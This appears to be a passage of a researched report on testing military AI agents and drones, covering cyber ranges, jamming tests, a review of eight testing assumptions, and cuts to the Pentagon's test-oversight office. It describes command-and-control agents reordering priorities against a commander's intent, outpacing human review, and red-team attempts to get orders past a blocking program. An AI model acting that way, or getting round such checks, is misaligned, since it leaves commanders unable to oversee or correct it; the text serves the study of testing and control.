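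A resident red team works for cyber ranges because many customers run similar software, so skills learned on one network are useful on the next. A red team testing a command-and-control agent needs people who know how armies deceive each other as well as hackers, because it also has to plant false reports that a staff officer would believe.

Automated attackers can stay on the range permanently, but a defending agent that practises against them for months may learn to beat only those attackers. According to the survey, results for cyber-defence agents still depend on particular scenarios and on assumptions about what the alarms detect. Researchers do not yet know whether the agents would cope with different alarms and changing threats.

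A resident jammer crew would already have the equipment and permits for a drone test, which would save much of the work of arranging one. But drone makers who return often would learn the crew's habits, so a range could keep the crew and regularly invite outsiders to direct it.

### Linked sites and central money

Linking cyber ranges works because networks can carry everything the participants exchange. This also holds for command-and-control agents, since headquarters in different places already work together over networks. Physical equipment can join if it reacts slowly enough for network delay not to matter. Cashman and colleagues report that the Pentagon's cyber training range can connect to Muscatatuck, a disused town in Indiana, and that the Cyber Yankee exercise extends into a real water treatment plant there every third year.

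A drone in flight tolerates less delay. CODE's engineers had to update its simulated jamming more than 50 times a second, or at least once every 20 milliseconds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a computer 4,000 kilometres away needs at least 40 milliseconds to receive the drone's position and reply. Every effect would arrive at least two updates late, so the computer has to be near the aircraft. If real jamming takes place at a site in Michigan, a network can send only a description of it to a mock town in Indiana, where a computer then has to simulate it.

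Central funding helped the National Cyber Range because many programmes wanted similar facilities and none had to build its own. The Pentagon could do the same for software-only AI by funding shared headquarters networks and computing power. According to the Department of Defense, its Test Resource Management Center, which runs the cyber ranges, is already investing in on-demand digital infrastructure for testers.

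Testing physical systems takes more than money from one office. The National Academies noted that many parties share the stewardship of American test ranges. A drone test under jamming may need one service's land, an intelligence agency's description of the enemy, and another agency's permission to transmit, which the office that paid for the jammer can't grant.

### Command-and-control agents and eight assumptions

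In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The announcement promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods could fulfil such promises. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 American, British and NATO documents and found that the practices rely on eight assumptions about the system under test, all of which AI agents weaken.

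| What testers assume | How an agent can upset it |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each | Two troop movements look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| They know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| The system's connections stay the same | An ally's system joins after the test |
| Repeated runs come from one stable process | Each step builds on the last, so small differences grow |
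| Results hold until somebody changes the system | The agent's memory changes while its version number doesn't |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as the situation develops |
| Tested parts predict the whole | Separate plans for supply, strikes and reconnaissance are each valid but contradict each other |
| A person can supervise | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can check them |

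On a software range, testers can run the whole group of agents together hundreds of times and count how often the supply plan assumes a different timetable from the strike plan. They can also record every source an agent consults, because the agent's choice of sources can confound an experiment. If the agent uses radar in simulated fog and cameras in clear weather, a worse result in fog may be due to the fog or to the radar data. Testers can separate the two by holding the sources constant in some runs.

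Some difficulties would remain even if a range copied a headquarters perfectly. If an agent moves a task down its list, it may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misunderstood the commander, and the output can look the same in both cases. Richard and colleagues found no established criterion for distinguishing the two. Testers can compare the agent's choices with those of experienced officers, but good officers also disagree with each other.

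Testing human supervision requires live people, who can't be reset between runs as a cyber range can. If an agent produces 120 recommendations an hour, an officer who reviews them all has 30 seconds for each. A high approval rate may mean that the recommendations are good or that the officer has stopped reading them. Testers could insert faulty recommendations and count how many the officer rejects, bringing in new officers once the first ones learn to expect them.

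The review recommends making narrower claims. Testers may be unable to show that an agent always plans well, but they can test a rule that restricts what it does. For example, a separate program could block any order that moves the unit protecting the main attack unless the commander has approved it. If 3,000 attempts to get such an order past the program all fail, testers can put an upper bound of about one in 1,000 on the breach rate for attempts of that kind. The claim covers only what the rule mentions, and someone must have thought to write the rule.

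Richard and colleagues inferred the eight weaknesses mostly from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing any agents in command posts. They relied on public documents and about a dozen interviews with people they knew, so secret programmes may have solved some of the problems. The review is a good checklist, but it doesn't measure how often each assumption fails.

### Portable kits and a joint digital range

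If no fixed range suits autonomous systems, testers can take the instruments to a place that does. DiNardo (2024), in *Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems*, reported that DOT&E was turning to portable kits after finding in 2023 that no national range was ready. A kit for the drone might contain tracking receivers, cameras, a small jammer and a computer for recording data, and testers could drive it to any suitable town.

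A kit can't supply airspace, permission to jam or a realistic enemy, and results from two towns are harder to compare than results from one range. It is better suited to checking whether range results hold elsewhere than to comparing competing drones. It is unclear how many kits the office built. The office's directorate for emerging technologies, a logical place to manage them, closed in the 2025 reorganisation. Britain has a similar aim. The UK government (2023) said its Project Zeus had produced a new model for testing autonomous systems, as part of a programme to adopt digital and deployable methods alongside better live ranges.

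The Pentagon's guidebook proposes a joint digital range for autonomy, which is closer to a cyber range. If a family of uncrewed vehicles shares one software framework, testers could use a common set of AI libraries, validated vehicle models and run-time assurance software to set up small experiments quickly. They would alternate between many simulated runs and a few realistic ones that check the simulation.

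The guidebook sets out a process for this range but doesn't describe a working facility that programmes can book. A future edition is due to detail the resources and list ranges and tools for autonomous systems. The range also depends on the shared framework. The drones in the Pentagon's recent trials came from many companies, and a common range would be of little use to them unless the Pentagon made a standard interface a condition of sale.

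### Who judges the results

The guidebook recommends that the government own the simulators, to keep evaluations separate from developers' goals. Government ownership alone doesn't make testing independent, because an armed service that wants a weapon may also own the range and employ the testers. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to provide an independent check. The services run the operational tests, and DOT&E oversees them and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

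Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified the 2025 cuts in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which said that redundant and non-essential work was affecting the Pentagon's ability to get the best systems to troops rapidly. The argument is especially strong for drones. If jammer crews change their methods every three months, a six-month test shows how a drone performs against methods the enemy has already dropped. Meanwhile, soldiers waiting for the result fight with older equipment, which may be worse than an imperfect new drone. Former officials told Defense One, in *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined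 some processes.

GAO also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, some of it in areas they didn't know. Stopping a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Oversight is especially limited for the faster routes for buying weapons. By February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier", a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, according to a letter of protest from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) that quotes the audit. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests, though this doesn't show that the services have done so.

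The case for independence rests on incentives. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, described the office as an "honest broker" whose reports balance the services' own accounts of their programmes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. In range tests of AI, testers can make a system look better than it is without lying, for example by choosing easy operating conditions or reusing scenarios the developers have seen. An outsider who knows the subject can notice this. A smaller office could still do much of this work if it had experts in each field, kept its own secret scenarios and joined trials from the start, so that independent judgment didn't require a separate test at the end.

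The office has recovered unevenly. According to GAO, it had 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, up from 30 just after the cuts. The cyber team had nine posts, down from ten, while the land warfare team had five, down from 19.

Outsiders also have less access since 30 July 2026, when the office moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports, including its lists of what the ranges lack, to a network that only authorised people can use. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The risk is real, but anyone who wanted the older reports had years to copy them, so the restriction mainly affects new ones. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026),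 Gabe Murphy of the pressure group Taxpayers for Common Sense argued that Congress would have much less information for deciding how to buy weapons.

Congress has pushed back. The 2026 defence act requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, and lawmakers praised the office in a non-binding statement alongside that year's spending bill, as Capaccio reported for Bloomberg. The House's 2027 defence bill includes a section on deputy directors for the office, according to the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor. The reorganisation had abolished the senior civilian posts of that name. Congress has been negotiating a final version of the 2027 act, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.
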